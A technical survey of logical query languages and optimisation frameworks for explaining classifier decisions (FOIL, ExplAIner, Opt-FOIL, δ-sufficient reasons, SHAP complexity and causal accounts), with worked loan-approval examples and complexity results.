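FOIL stands for "first-order interpretability logic". Its variables range over *partial inputs*, which are rows where each feature is 0, 1 or blank (written "?"). For example, (1,1,?,?) describes any loan application with no collateral and an earlier default. The *completions* of this partial input are the four full inputs made by filling in its blanks. Four features give 3⁴ = 81 partial inputs, of which 16 have no blanks.

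FOIL has only two basic relations:

- **x ⊆ y**, read "x is contained in y", holds if y has the same value as x wherever x is not blank. For example, (1,1,?,?) is contained in (1,1,0,?) but not in (1,0,1,1).
- **Pos(x)** holds if x has no blanks and the model's output for x is 1.

Everything else comes from joining these with "and" (∧), "not" (¬), "if … then" (→), "for all" (∀) and "there is" (∃). Two helpful formulas are

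Full(x) = ∀y (x ⊆ y → y ⊆ x)

AllPos(x) = ∀y ((x ⊆ y ∧ Full(y)) → Pos(y)).

Full(x) means that x has no blanks, because nothing larger contains it. AllPos(x) means that every completion of x has the output 1, and AllNeg(x) is the same for the output 0. The weak abductive explanation and the abductive explanation are then

wAXp(x,y) = Full(x) ∧ y ⊆ x ∧ (Pos(x) → AllPos(y)) ∧ (¬Pos(x) → AllNeg(y))

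AXp(x,y) = wAXp(x,y) ∧ ∀z (z ⊂ y → ¬wAXp(x,z)),

where z ⊂ y means that z is contained in y and differs from it. The first formula requires x to be a full input, y to be part of x, and every completion of y to have the same output as x. The second adds that nothing smaller inside y would do.

In example A, the model is "x1 and (x2 or (x3 and x4))". For x = (1,1,1,1) and y = (1,?,1,1), the bank refuses both completions of y, (1,0,1,1) and (1,1,1,1), so wAXp(x,y) holds. Blanking any other feature as well would allow a completion that gets the loan, such as (1,0,0,1) for the third feature, so AXp(x,y) also holds. The partial input (1,1,1,?) satisfies wAXp but not AXp, because its first two features alone, (1,1,?,?), already guarantee the refusal.

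FOIL can also express questions about fairness. Arenas and colleagues call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as age or sex, would reverse it, though they note that this misses other forms of unfairness. If low income were a protected feature in example A, the refusal of (1,0,1,1) would be biased, because (1,0,0,1) gets the loan. The refusal of (1,1,1,1) would not be, since a higher income alone would not reverse it. Putting "there is an x" in front of the formula turns the question about one decision into a question about the whole model.

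### Why FOIL cannot express "fewest features"

A minimum abductive explanation has the fewest features possible. FOIL can state that a partial input has exactly two filled-in features, or exactly ten, but larger numbers need longer formulas. A formula could therefore define the minimum for models with at most ten features by listing every possible size. However, *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2023) proves that no single FOIL formula defines it for models of every size, even if all the models are decision trees.

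Their proof uses a model with two blocks of features that outputs 1 if all the features in at least one block are 1. At the instance where all features are 1, the two blocks are the only abductive explanations. In one version of the model, both blocks have N features, and in another, the first has N and the second has N + 1. The second block is a minimum explanation only when the blocks are the same size, so a formula for minimum explanations would have to be true of that block in one version and false in the other.

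No formula can do this for every N, which can be proved with a game. A formula's *depth*, k, is the largest number of nested "for all" and "there is" phrases in it. Two players play k rounds. In each round, the first player picks a partial input in either version of the model, and the second player picks one in the other version. The second player wins if each pick is a positive input exactly when its counterpart is, and one pick contains another exactly when their counterparts do. By a classical theorem of logic, if the second player can always win, every formula of depth k has the same truth value in both versions.

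The second player can win if N is at least 3^k. Each pick splits a block into features with the value 0, features with the value 1 and blanks. The second player copies the exact size of a small part, but can match a large part with any other large part. Each round splits a part into at most three, so the exact size of a block of at least 3^k features doesn't matter for k rounds. A formula of depth 5 therefore cannot distinguish 243 features from 244.

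### NP, oracles and the polynomial hierarchy

FOIL's other difficulty is that some queries need a lot of computation. A yes-or-no problem is in *NP* if every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For example, an input that makes a large circuit output 1 proves that the circuit can output 1. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

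An *NP oracle* is an imaginary device that answers any question in NP in one step. The closest real thing is a SAT solver, a program that solves constraints on yes-or-no values. These solvers are good enough that researchers often treat a problem as manageable if it needs only a reasonable number of oracle calls.

The *polynomial hierarchy* ranks problems by how many times their definitions alternate between "there is" and "for all". NP is the first level, with a single "there is". A second-level problem has the form "is there a choice that works against every response?", and each further level adds an alternation. If the levels are all different, as most researchers believe, a polynomial number of calls to an NP oracle can't solve the hardest problems on the second level or above.

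AllPos is easy to check on a decision tree. A program follows every branch compatible with the partial input and sees whether any ends in 0. But in 2021, Arenas and colleagues found a FOIL query that is NP-hard even on decision trees. It holds if a partial input has a *stable* completion, one whose output is 1 and stays 1 after any single change. In example B, the paperwork check "not x1, or x2", only (0,1) is stable, so (0,?) satisfies the query and (1,?) does not.

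In their 2023 paper, Arenas and colleagues proved that for every level of the hierarchy, some FOIL query is at least as hard on decision trees as any problem on that level. This is because a tree can store a long list of conditions. Its top features select a condition and the branch below tests it, so requiring the output 1 for *every* selection means requiring all the conditions at once. A query with one "there is" followed by one "for all" can therefore express any problem in NP, even though each condition is trivial to test, and queries with more alternations reach the higher levels.

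The hardest of these queries are unlikely to interest anyone who wants an explanation, but a language that allows them can't guarantee that every query will finish.

### ExplAIner: one more relation and fewer quantifiers

In July 2026, Arenas and colleagues introduced the language ExplAIner to solve both problems. It adds the relation x ≼ y, which holds if y has at least as many filled-in features as x. With x ≺ y for "x has fewer", the minimum abductive explanation becomes

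mAXp(x,y) = wAXp(x,y) ∧ ∀z (z ≺ y → ¬wAXp(x,z)).

In example A, (1,?,1,1) no longer qualifies, because (1,1,?,?) is smaller and also guarantees the refusal. The language still needs containment, because ≼ cannot distinguish (1,?) from (?,1).

ExplAIner also takes AllPos and AllNeg as basic predicates, which a program can evaluate directly from the model. It then uses three layers to restrict how people may combine them.

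| Layer | Contents | Cost of checking a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic | Any first-order formula with ⊆ and ≼, but nothing about the model | Polynomial time |
| Quantified | Atomic formulas, AllPos and AllNeg, joined by "and", "or" and "not", with "there is a partial input" or "for every value of a single feature" in front | In NP |
| Full language | Quantified formulas joined by "and", "or" and "not" | A fixed number of calls to an NP oracle |

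The last two complexity results hold for any type of model for which AllPos and AllNeg take polynomial time. Formulas in the atomic layer take little computation to evaluate because their truth depends only on a few counts. For x = (1,1,1,1) and y = (1,?,1,1), three features are 1 in both, and one is 1 in x and blank in y. These two counts determine whether each atomic formula about the pair is true, and a program can turn such a formula into simple arithmetic on the counts.

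In the full language, "not" can turn "there is" into "for all", which lets users express mAXp. Users cannot write an unrestricted "for all" inside a "there is", or the reverse, which rules out the alternations that made FOIL so hard.

To check a proposed minimum explanation, a program first tests directly whether the explanation guarantees the prediction. It then makes one solver call to look for a smaller one that also guarantees it. The number of calls depends on the query, not the model, although each call may take longer for a larger model.

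ExplAIner covers abductive and contrastive explanations in their weak, subset-minimal and smallest versions, as well as minimum change required, maximum change allowed, and necessary and relevant features. Its contrastive explanations list the features that stay fixed, so the best ones are the largest. In example A, (?,1,1,1) stands for the contrastive explanation {1}.

A feature is relevant if *there is* an abductive explanation containing it. Stating this directly breaks the rule about alternation, because a set is an abductive explanation only if *all* smaller sets fail to guarantee the prediction. Arenas and colleagues instead look for any set that guarantees the prediction but stops doing so when the feature is removed. Removing other unnecessary features from that set eventually gives an abductive explanation, which must still contain the feature because the set without it was not enough.

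In example A, {1,3,4} guarantees the refusal and {1,4} does not, so low income is relevant. In example B, the only set that contains self-employment and guarantees the result at (1,1) is {1,2}. Removing self-employment leaves {2}, which still guarantees the result, so self-employment is irrelevant.

### Opt-FOIL: finding the explanation

Checking a proposed explanation is easier than finding one. For some ExplAIner queries, Arenas and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of oracle calls is not enough to find an answer, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. They therefore define a smaller language, Opt-FOIL, in which every query has the form

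min[φ(x), ρ(y,z)].

Here the explanation must satisfy φ, a condition from the quantified layer, and ρ, an order from the atomic layer, defines when y is better than z. When φ is wAXp, setting ρ to y ⊂ z gives abductive explanations, and setting it to y ≺ z gives minimum ones.

The algorithm uses a solver to find any partial input that satisfies the condition, then a better one, and repeats until no better one exists. For the minimum explanation in example A, it might find (1,1,1,1), then (1,?,1,1), then (1,1,?,?), and stop.

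The search takes at most polynomially many steps, although there are 3ⁿ partial inputs. Suppose first that the order does not mention particular features, and that the search visits two partial inputs with equal numbers of zeros, ones and blanks. Some rearrangement of the features turns the better one into the worse one. Repeating this rearrangement gives a worse partial input each time but eventually restores the original, which would then be better than itself. No order allows this, so the search visits at most one partial input for each combination of counts. With four features, that is at most 15 of the 81 partial inputs, and with 100 features, at most 5,151. The limit is higher for orders that mention particular features, but it is still polynomial.

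Users can define their own orders. Arenas and colleagues give one that ignores a chosen feature, such as gender, when comparing explanations. The ignored feature can still appear in the answer, which a user may not expect. If the order ignores high debts in example A, {1,2,4} counts as no worse than {1,2}, so the answer may include high debts for no reason. A user who wants to keep a feature out of the explanation can exclude it in the condition instead.

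Conditions can also combine several requirements. The following query finds a smallest set of features that explains the predictions for two applicants, u₁ and u₂:

min[wAXp(u₁,x) ∧ wAXp(u₂,x), y ≺ z].

In example A, let u₁ be the applicant (1,1,1,1) and u₂ the applicant (1,0,1,1), who has no earlier default. The answer is (1,?,1,1), meaning that both applicants lack collateral and have low incomes and high debts. A bank could give both of them this same reason. There is a shorter explanation for u₁, {1,2}, but it does not apply to u₂.

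With the order y ⊂ z, which Arenas and colleagues use in their version of this query, the answer is always minimal for each applicant separately, although they warn that it may not be. If a smaller set inside the answer guaranteed the first applicant's prediction, it would also guarantee the second's, because the second applicant shares all the values in the answer. The smaller set would then be a better common explanation than the answer, which the query rules out.

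Another query finds a second explanation once the user has seen a first one, e:

min[wAXp(u,x) ∧ ¬(e ⊆ x), y ⊂ z].

If e is (1,1,?,?) in example A, the answer is (1,?,1,1). Adding a new condition after each answer would eventually list every abductive explanation, but the query would grow each time, so the guarantee for a fixed query would not cover the whole list.

### Tests on decision trees

Arenas and colleagues developed an earlier version of these languages, for decision trees only, in a 2023 paper. The core language, DT-FOIL, lets "for all" and "there is" range only over the tree's nodes and leaves, except in formulas that don't involve the model. Every DT-FOIL query takes polynomial time to evaluate, but the language cannot express the minimum abductive explanation unless NP problems can be solved in polynomial time. Two extensions, Q-DT-FOIL and Opt-DT-FOIL, correspond to ExplAIner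 and Opt-FOIL, which cover a wider range of models.

Their program translates queries into constraints for a SAT solver. It answered the paper's queries in seconds on trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of features. The time depended strongly on tree size for some notions, such as abductive explanations, but for maximum change allowed it seemed to depend only on the number of features.

They also ran four queries on trees with 500 leaves, which they had trained on black-and-white images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels.

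| Query | Result |
|---|---|
| Minimum abductive explanation for a 1 | A slanted stripe of white pixels with black pixels around it |
| Minimum change required for a 3 | One extra white pixel |
| Maximum change allowed for an 8 | All the pixels at once |
| Smallest set of pixels that determines the tree's answer for every image | A subset around the centre |

The first result is much easier to understand than the roughly 500-pixel explanations that Ignatiev and colleagues found for neural networks, although the models and tasks were different. The third result is unsurprising if this tree's answer for the 8 was "no", because each tree only decides whether an image shows one particular digit, and the negative would be likely to get a "no" too. The last result suggests that a developer could crop the images, although a tree with 500 leaves has only 499 tests and so could never have used all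 784 pixels.

The general method for atomic formulas takes polynomial time in theory, but its constant factor is too large for practical use. Arenas and colleagues therefore hand-wrote efficient translations for their program, covering common relations such as ≼ and the comparison of distances. A user who defines a new order may have to write a new translation too, even though the query language was meant to let users describe an explanation without programming the search for it.

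### Models outside the guarantees

All these languages assume features and outputs that are 0 or 1. Numerical features in a tree are only a small obstacle, because a tree compares them with a limited number of thresholds. If a tree tests whether age is at most 16 or at most 24, it treats 17 and 19 alike. A query about people aged 18 or under adds a third threshold, and four yes-or-no features can record which of the four resulting ranges an age falls in. The 2021 prototype by Arenas and colleagues does this conversion automatically. It answered 20 handwritten queries about students' grades in under a second each, on trees with up to 400 leaves. The languages would need to be extended to handle models with three or more classes.

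The requirement that AllPos and AllNeg be easy to check is more restrictive. Decision trees and some kinds of logical circuit meet it, but neural networks generally don't. In the deletion procedure of Ignatiev and colleagues, checking whether a single set of features guaranteed the prediction already took a solver call. People can still write ExplAIner queries about a neural network, but the guarantee of a fixed number of calls no longer applies. For some types of model, only one of the two checks is easy. Queries that use only that check keep the guarantee. When the easy check is AllPos, these include the query for minimum change required.

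### A logic of "other things being equal"

*A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) uses modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. Its formulas describe one current input, such as the applicant's. If X is a set of features, [X]φ means that φ holds for every possible input that agrees with the current one on X, and ⟨X⟩φ means that φ holds for at least one such input.

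In example A, [{1,2}]refuse is true for the applicant at (1,1,1,1), because missing collateral and an earlier default guarantee the refusal. The formula ⟨{2,3,4}⟩grant is true as well, since the applicant could get the loan with the other three facts unchanged. To state that {1,2} is an abductive explanation, one can write

[{1,2}]refuse ∧ ⟨{1}⟩grant ∧ ⟨{2}⟩grant.

This formula names particular features, so a different explanation needs a different formula. In FOIL, by contrast, one formula defines abductive explanations for every model and instance. The modal logic would also be clumsy for stating that an explanation has the fewest features, because the formula would have to list every smaller set of features and rule each one out.

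Liu and Lorini's models can have any finite number of classes, so a formula can distinguish "grant" from "refer to an employee". The models can also leave out impossible inputs, whereas AllPos in ExplAIner always covers every way of filling in the blanks. Two extensions describe changes to the model and uncertainty about which input it has received.

Arenas and colleagues measure how hard it is to evaluate a query on a given model, whereas Liu and Lorini study whether some model and input could make a formula true. Liu and Lorini also provide complete proof systems for the laws that hold for all models. With no limit on the number of features, deciding whether a formula can be true is complete for NEXPTIME, a class that allows exponentially long proofs and is provably harder than NP. With a fixed, finite set of features, it takes polynomial time. Their logic is therefore better suited to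 proving general facts about explanations than to computing the explanation for one applicant.

### Scores such as SHAP

None of these query languages has a way to state a SHAP score. In example A, calculating the score requires knowing that the bank refuses five of the eight completions of (1,?,?,?), along with similar counts for every other set of features. ExplAIner can compare how many features two partial inputs fill in, but it has no construct for counting completions. In 2021, Arenas and colleagues wrote that FOIL would need such a construct and a way to go through all sets of features. The lack of a counting construct also affects δ-sufficient reasons, which depend on the share of completions that keep the prediction.

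Computational difficulty does not explain SHAP's absence. When features are independent, computing exact SHAP scores for decision trees takes polynomial time, while finding a minimum abductive explanation, which Opt-FOIL can express, is NP-hard. ExplAIner can express part of the information in the corrected SHAP scores of Létoffé and colleagues. A corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant, so a query can establish whether self-employment has a score of zero in example B, but not that filing accounts has a score of 1.

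## One optimisation problem for many explanations, and its cost

In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Shahaf Bassan, Xuanxiang Huang and Guy Katz start from the probabilities that these query languages cannot express. They treat sufficient and contrastive explanations, local and global, strict and probabilistic, as solutions to one problem, which is to find a smallest set of features S with

u(S) ≥ δ.

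Here u is a value function and δ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The choice of u determines the type of explanation. In the table, f is the model, v the instance, z a random input and R the set of features outside S.

| Explanation | u(S) |
|---|---|
| Local sufficient | Pr[f(z) = f(v), given z_S = v_S] |
| Local contrastive | Pr[f(z) ≠ f(v), given z_R = v_R] |
| Global sufficient | The first probability, averaged over random instances v |
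| Global contrastive | The second probability, averaged over random instances v |

The first row is the probability that defines a δ-sufficient reason. The third is the probability that two random inputs have the same output, given that they agree on S. A "smallest" set can mean either the one with the fewest features or a *subset-minimal* one, meaning that none of its proper subsets reaches the threshold.

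The unification is exact for sufficient explanations but looser for contrastive ones. With δ = 1, the first row gives abductive explanations. Bassan, Huang and Katz also use δ = 1 for strict contrastive explanations, which doesn't fit the definition. The definition only requires that some change to S reverses the prediction, so any probability above 0 is enough. The probability can't reach 1 if the random input might be the instance itself. The strict global version requires that changing S can reverse every prediction, which no single threshold on an average expresses.

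### What adding a feature does to the value

In example B, the paperwork check "not x1, or x2" at the instance (1,1), the four functions have these values:

| u(S) | No features | {1} | {2} | {1,2} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local sufficient | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Local contrastive | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Global sufficient | 5/8 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Global contrastive | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |

Adding self-employment (x1) to the empty set lowers the local sufficient value from 3/4 to 1/2, whereas the global values never fall. Three properties describe such patterns:

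- u is *monotone* if adding a feature never lowers it.
- u is *supermodular* if a feature adds at least as much to a larger set as to any smaller set inside it.
- u is *submodular* if a feature adds at most as much to the larger set.

In example B, x1 adds 1/8 to the global sufficient value of the empty set and 1/4 to that of {2}, as supermodularity requires. It adds 1/4 to the global contrastive value of the empty set and 1/8 to that of {2}, as submodularity requires. Local values follow neither pattern in general. In example A (the bank's refusal), low income adds 1/16 to the local sufficient value of the empty set, nothing to that of {2} and 1/8 to that of {1}.

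Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that the global values are monotone for every model and distribution. For a yes-or-no model, take all inputs that share some values on S, and let p be the share of them with output 1. Two of these inputs have the same output with probability p² + (1 − p)². Adding a feature splits the group into two parts, with shares q₀ and q₁ of the inputs and rates p₀ and p₁ of output 1. The average chance of agreement then rises by

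2q₀q₁(p₁ − p₀)²,

which is never negative. Learning that one applicant is self-employed can make that applicant's result harder to predict, but on average over applicants, another fact never makes results less predictable.

The other two properties require independent features. In the earlier example, the model refuses everyone with a low income and ignores debts, and the two features agree for 90% of applicants. Adding debts to the empty set raises the global sufficient value from 0.5 to 0.82, but adding debts after income does not raise it at all. The function is therefore not supermodular, because the increment shrinks as the set grows.

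### Why these properties help a search

If u is monotone, dropping features one at a time gives a subset-minimal explanation, for the same reason as with abductive explanations. For the global sufficient value in example B at δ = 3/4, this search can drop either feature and must then stop. The search can fail for local values, as the earlier examples of δ-sufficient reasons showed. For local contrastive values at δ = 1/2, it can't start, because the full set has a value of only 1/4, although {2} reaches 1/2.

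A program can instead look for an explanation with few features by starting with the empty set and repeatedly adding the feature that raises u the most. For submodular functions, a classical theorem limits how much larger the result can be than the smallest possible explanation. This limit grows with the logarithm of the ratio between u for all features and the smallest u for a single feature. For supermodular functions, the limit is weaker and also depends on how strongly the increments grow.

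Bassan, Huang and Katz apply these limits to neural networks, with a fixed dataset as the distribution, and conclude that the factor is constant, of the order of the logarithm of the number of rows. But they assume independent features, which severely restricts the dataset. If n yes-or-no features all vary and are exactly independent, all 2ⁿ combinations must appear. The logarithm of the number of rows is then proportional to n, so returning every feature would satisfy a limit of that order.

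### What is easy and what is hard

In the next table, "easy" means a polynomial-time method exists and "hard" means the problem is NP-hard or worse. A voting ensemble is a set of decision trees that chooses the class by majority vote.

| Task | Decision tree | Voting ensemble | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual with the fewest changes | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Abductive explanation | Easy | Hard | Hard |
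| Minimum abductive explanation | Hard | Harder | Harder |
| Subset-minimal local δ-sufficient reason, independent features | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Subset-minimal global δ-sufficient reason, independent features | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Subset-minimal global δ-sufficient reason, fixed dataset | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Exact SHAP scores, marginal averaging | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Exact SHAP scores, conditional averaging, some correlated distributions | Hard | Hard | Hard |

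"Harder" here means at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proves the results on counterfactuals and minimum explanations for trees and neural networks.

For decision trees, accepting exceptions makes the search harder. A program can find an abductive explanation of a tree's prediction in polynomial time, but Arenas and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method finds a subset-minimal δ-sufficient reason for every δ. Approximating the smallest set is also hard. According to *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023), it is NP-hard to distinguish a tree with a very small, very reliable set from one where even mildly reliable sets must include almost all the features.

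Arenas and colleagues also found easier cases, such as trees in which each feature can push the output in only one direction. A program can first drop the features whose values count against the prediction, which can only raise the probability. Dropping any of the remaining features can never raise it, so dropping them one at a time works. In example B, the program drops self-employment first, and at δ = 3/4 the search then correctly reaches the empty set. For other trees, they report that SAT solvers can handle practical cases.

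Some of the results for trees are reversed for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a cutoff. Barceló and colleagues show that minimum abductive explanations are easy to compute for these classifiers, because a program can rank the features by how strongly they support the prediction and hold the top ones fixed until they guarantee it. But counting the completions with a given output is easy for trees and *#P-hard* for linear classifiers, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of any NP problem.

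Counting also determines how hard SHAP scores are to compute. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that, when features are independent, computing exact scores is essentially as hard as computing the model's average output. That average is easy to compute for linear regression but #P-hard for logistic regression, which passes a similar weighted sum through an S-shaped curve. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) provides the efficient method mentioned earlier for decision trees and some logical circuits.

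*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of SHAP and shows that the difficulty of computing them depends heavily on the type of output. Exact SHAP scores are easy to compute for an ensemble that adds up its trees' numbers, because Shapley values are additive, but hard for one that takes a majority vote. A developer can avoid the hard problem by explaining the ensemble's numerical output instead of its final class, provided the user wants that output explained.

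Correlated features widen the gap in computational difficulty between marginal and conditional averaging. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2024) shows that conditional scores for decision trees can be computed in polynomial time when each feature depends only on the one before it. Marzouk and colleagues show that computing these scores becomes #P-hard if hidden states link the features, and NP-hard if the distribution comes from an arbitrary dataset. Marginal scores for trees can be computed in polynomial time in all these cases.

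### When global explanations are easier

For decision trees with independent features, finding a subset-minimal δ-sufficient reason takes less computation for the whole model than for a single prediction. A program can compute the global value of a feature set by going through all pairs of leaves with the same output, and the search works because this value is monotonic. The local value of a feature set is also easy to compute, but the search can get stuck.

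For neural networks, the advantage comes from the dataset. A program runs the network once on each row and then only compares rows, however complicated the network is. When features are drawn independently instead of from a dataset, the global problem is hard too. At δ = 1, solving it requires finding every feature that ever affects the output, and even deciding whether a network's output ever changes is NP-hard.

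Bassan, Huang and Katz claim that local explanations of neural networks remain hard on a fixed dataset, but they treat missing features differently in the global and local cases. Their global method conditions on a feature set S by comparing rows that agree on S. To prove local hardness, they use a dataset with a single all-zeros row and explain the all-ones instance by running the network on mixtures of the two. This is marginal averaging, under which global values are not always monotone. Suppose a model outputs 1 when its two features differ, and the dataset contains only (0,0) and (1,1). Both rows have output 0, so the empty set has value 1. Holding x1 fixed while drawing x2 from a random row produces (0,1) or (1,0) half the time, which changes the output to 1, so the value falls to 1/2.

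If both sides condition on matching rows, the δ = 1 problem used in the hardness proof becomes easy, because a program only needs to check that all matching rows have the instance's output. The proof therefore doesn't show that local explanations are harder when both sides average the same way. This objection doesn't apply to the result for decision trees, because marginal and conditional averaging are the same when features are independent.

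### Explaining numbers as well as classes

The framework above covers classifiers and returns sets of features. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) covers both classification and regression, but only explanations of why the model gave its output, not contrastive ones. Each explanation gives weights to at most k features, and the weighted sum must equal the model's output for the instance. In the paper's example, a bank charges a customer 8% interest. A low debt ratio lowers the rate by 3 percentage points, and a short credit history raises it by 11. A set containing these two features would not show that their effects are opposite.

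They code features as −1 or 1 and scale outputs to lie between −1 and 1. If w·z is the weighted sum for an input z, the *relevance error* is the average of

¼(f(z) − f(v))²

over random inputs with w·z = w·v. For a classifier with outputs −1 and 1, this is the share of those inputs that receive a different class. If no weights can cancel each other, the inputs are exactly those that agree with v on the chosen features, and the error is 1 minus the probability in a δ-sufficient reason.

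Finding the smallest relevance error for a neural network is NP^PP-hard, which means that it combines a search over sets with a counting problem for each set. Koriche and colleagues therefore minimize the *fidelity error*, the average of ¼(f(z) − w·z)² over all random inputs, which a program can estimate from samples. They prove that

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error,

where a larger σ keeps the random inputs closer to the instance. The bound holds because w·z equals f(v) on every input that counts towards the relevance error, so the two errors are the same there. Those inputs include all that agree with v on the k chosen features, which have a total probability of at least (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k).

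With five features, the factor is 32 at σ = 0, where all inputs are equally likely, and about 1.3 at σ = 3. But at σ = 3 each feature keeps its value with 95% probability, so the tighter guarantee mostly covers inputs that hardly differ from the instance.

Koriche and colleagues tested an exact solver and a faster approximate method. Both consistently had a lower relevance error than LIME, and their relevance errors rarely differed by more than a few hundredths. LIME sometimes had a lower fidelity error, because its linear model doesn't have to match the prediction at the instance. The new methods did better on the quantity they target, but this doesn't show that people would find their explanations more useful.

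### Whether low cost is a reason to prefer an explanation

Barceló and colleagues propose calling one class of models more interpretable than another if questions about its predictions take less computation to answer. This definition fits the common view that decision trees and linear models are easier to understand than neural networks. It doesn't rank trees against linear models, because which of them takes less computation depends on the question. They use the amount of computation only as a formal proxy for interpretability, and acknowledge that most definitions of interpretability refer to people.

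Worst-case results are also a poor guide to how hard a particular model is to explain. Ignatiev and colleagues could explain small neural networks, although the problem is hard in general. An explanation that is easy to compute can still contain too many features for anyone to read.

Computation time is a good reason to choose between explanations that answer the same question, such as an abductive explanation and a minimum one, but a poor reason to answer a different question. At δ = 3/4 in example B, {1} is a valid global explanation that a program can find quickly. But a bank that gave it to the applicant at (1,1) would be naming self-employment, which is irrelevant to that applicant's result.

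## Causal accounts of what explanations share

Query languages and optimisation problems unify explanations by their form. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, looks instead at what explanations are about, and argues that explainable AI is "causality in disguise". Many researchers blame the field's disagreements on the lack of a ground truth, meaning a correct explanation to check the others against. Karimi replies that there is one, namely the causal model of the system in question. The argument runs as follows:

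1. People ask what explains the distribution of the data, which factors generate the data, how a model turns inputs into outputs, how its internal mechanisms work, why it made a decision, and why the decision would differ for another input.
2. Each of these six questions concerns observations, interventions or counterfactuals.
3. The true causal model answers all six correctly, and no other causal model does.
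4. Explanation methods are therefore attempts to estimate parts of a causal model, and the field will stay divided until researchers actively look for that model.

### Causes in the model and causes in the world

A *structural causal model* consists of variables, an equation that computes each variable from its direct causes and from background factors, and a probability distribution over the background factors. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation and leaving the others unchanged. Intervening on a variable differs from observing its value. If low income causes high debts, someone's high debts are evidence of a low income, but lending them more money does not lower their income.

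Suppose the bank that subtracts an applicant's debts from twice their income also adds 4 points for a degree. An applicant with no degree, an income of 30 and debts of 20 (in thousands of pounds) scores 40 and needs 50. Suppose too that a degree would have raised their income by 6.

| | Income | Debts | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual application | 30 | 20 | 40 | Refuse |
| Degree added to the form only | 30 | 20 | 44 | Refuse |
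| Degree earned | 36 | 20 | 56 | Grant |

The claim "a degree would have reversed the refusal" is false if it means changing the degree entry in the input to the bank's program, but true if it means that the applicant had actually earned a degree. Marginal averaging corresponds to changing the input, while conditional averaging follows correlations, which need not be causal.

The calculation for the earned degree uses a method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It infers the background factors from what happened (an income of 30 without a degree), intervenes on the degree, and recomputes everything that depends on it.

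Karimi wants counterfactual explanations to reflect what would happen in the world if a person acted on them. Advice to get more education treats education as if it could change alone, but a person who earns a degree also gets older, and the degree affects their salary.

Karimi interprets LIME's weights as an estimate of a structural equation that holds near the instance. Because LIME changes features independently, it also queries the model on combinations of feature values that do not occur, and the weights may reflect arbitrary behaviour there. This is a problem for someone who wants to learn about real applicants, but changing features independently is a valid intervention for someone testing the bank's program, which accepts any combination.

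### Whether a causal model would end the disagreement

Karimi states the third premise as two theorems. The first is that access to the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six questions. The second is that a model with a wrong equation or a wrong distribution of background factors fails on at least one. Both follow almost directly from Karimi's definition of a correct answer as the one the true causal model gives, and from the assumption that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one question. Karimi denies that the result is a tautology and presents the true causal model as an ideal that researchers approximate but rarely have, like the best possible classifier.

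The conclusion about disagreement does not follow, at least for explanations of the model itself. The tables for examples A and B give the output for every possible intervention on the inputs, so they are complete causal accounts of how the inputs determine the output. Yet SHAP and abductive explanations still disagree about self-employment in example B. Likewise, the bank's formula does not settle whether to compare the applicant's income with zero or with the average. These methods disagree because they answer different questions. A causal model of the world could settle a narrower dispute, such as whether a degree would really have helped.

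### Necessity, sufficiency and responsibility

Pearl also defines two probabilities that measure how strongly a fact x causes an outcome y. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that y would not have occurred without x, given that both occurred. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that y would have occurred if x had, given that neither occurred.

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, define two related measures that need no causal reading. For a condition c and a random input z,

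sufficiency = Pr[ f(z) = y | z satisfies c ],

necessity = Pr[ z satisfies c | f(z) = y ].

In example A, where the model is "x1 and (x2 or (x3 and x4))", the values for a refusal are:

| Fact | Sufficiency (Pearl) | Sufficiency (Watson and colleagues) | Necessity (Pearl) | Necessity (Watson and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing collateral | 5/8 | 5/8 | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier default | 3/7 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 4/5 |
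| Low income | 1/6 | 3/8 | 1/3 | 3/5 |
| High debts | 1/6 | 3/8 | 1/3 | 3/5 |

For example, the model refuses four possible applicants who have an earlier default. Three of them would get the loan if they had no earlier default, so Pearl's necessity is 3/4. The model refuses five applicants in total, and four of them have an earlier default, so the other measure is 4/5.

All these numbers are averages over possible applicants. For one applicant whose features are all known, Pearl's necessity is either 1 or 0. At (1,1,1,1), it is 1 for missing collateral and 0 for the other facts, which matches the occlusion scores.

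Watson and colleagues prove that their sufficiency measure links several kinds of explanation:

- The precision of an anchor is the sufficiency of its rule.
- For a yes-or-no model, SHAP's value function is the sufficiency of a set of fixed features, so a SHAP score is the average amount a feature adds to it.
- A counterfactual is the cheapest change that is sufficient for a different outcome.
- With a suitably constructed distribution, the measure also gives both of Pearl's probabilities.

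Their program, LENS, lists all the minimal conditions whose sufficiency reaches a threshold. On 100 German credit applications with a threshold of 0.9, its conditions always reached the threshold, while Anchors fell short on 14%. LENS does this by checking every set of features, which is impractical when there are many features.

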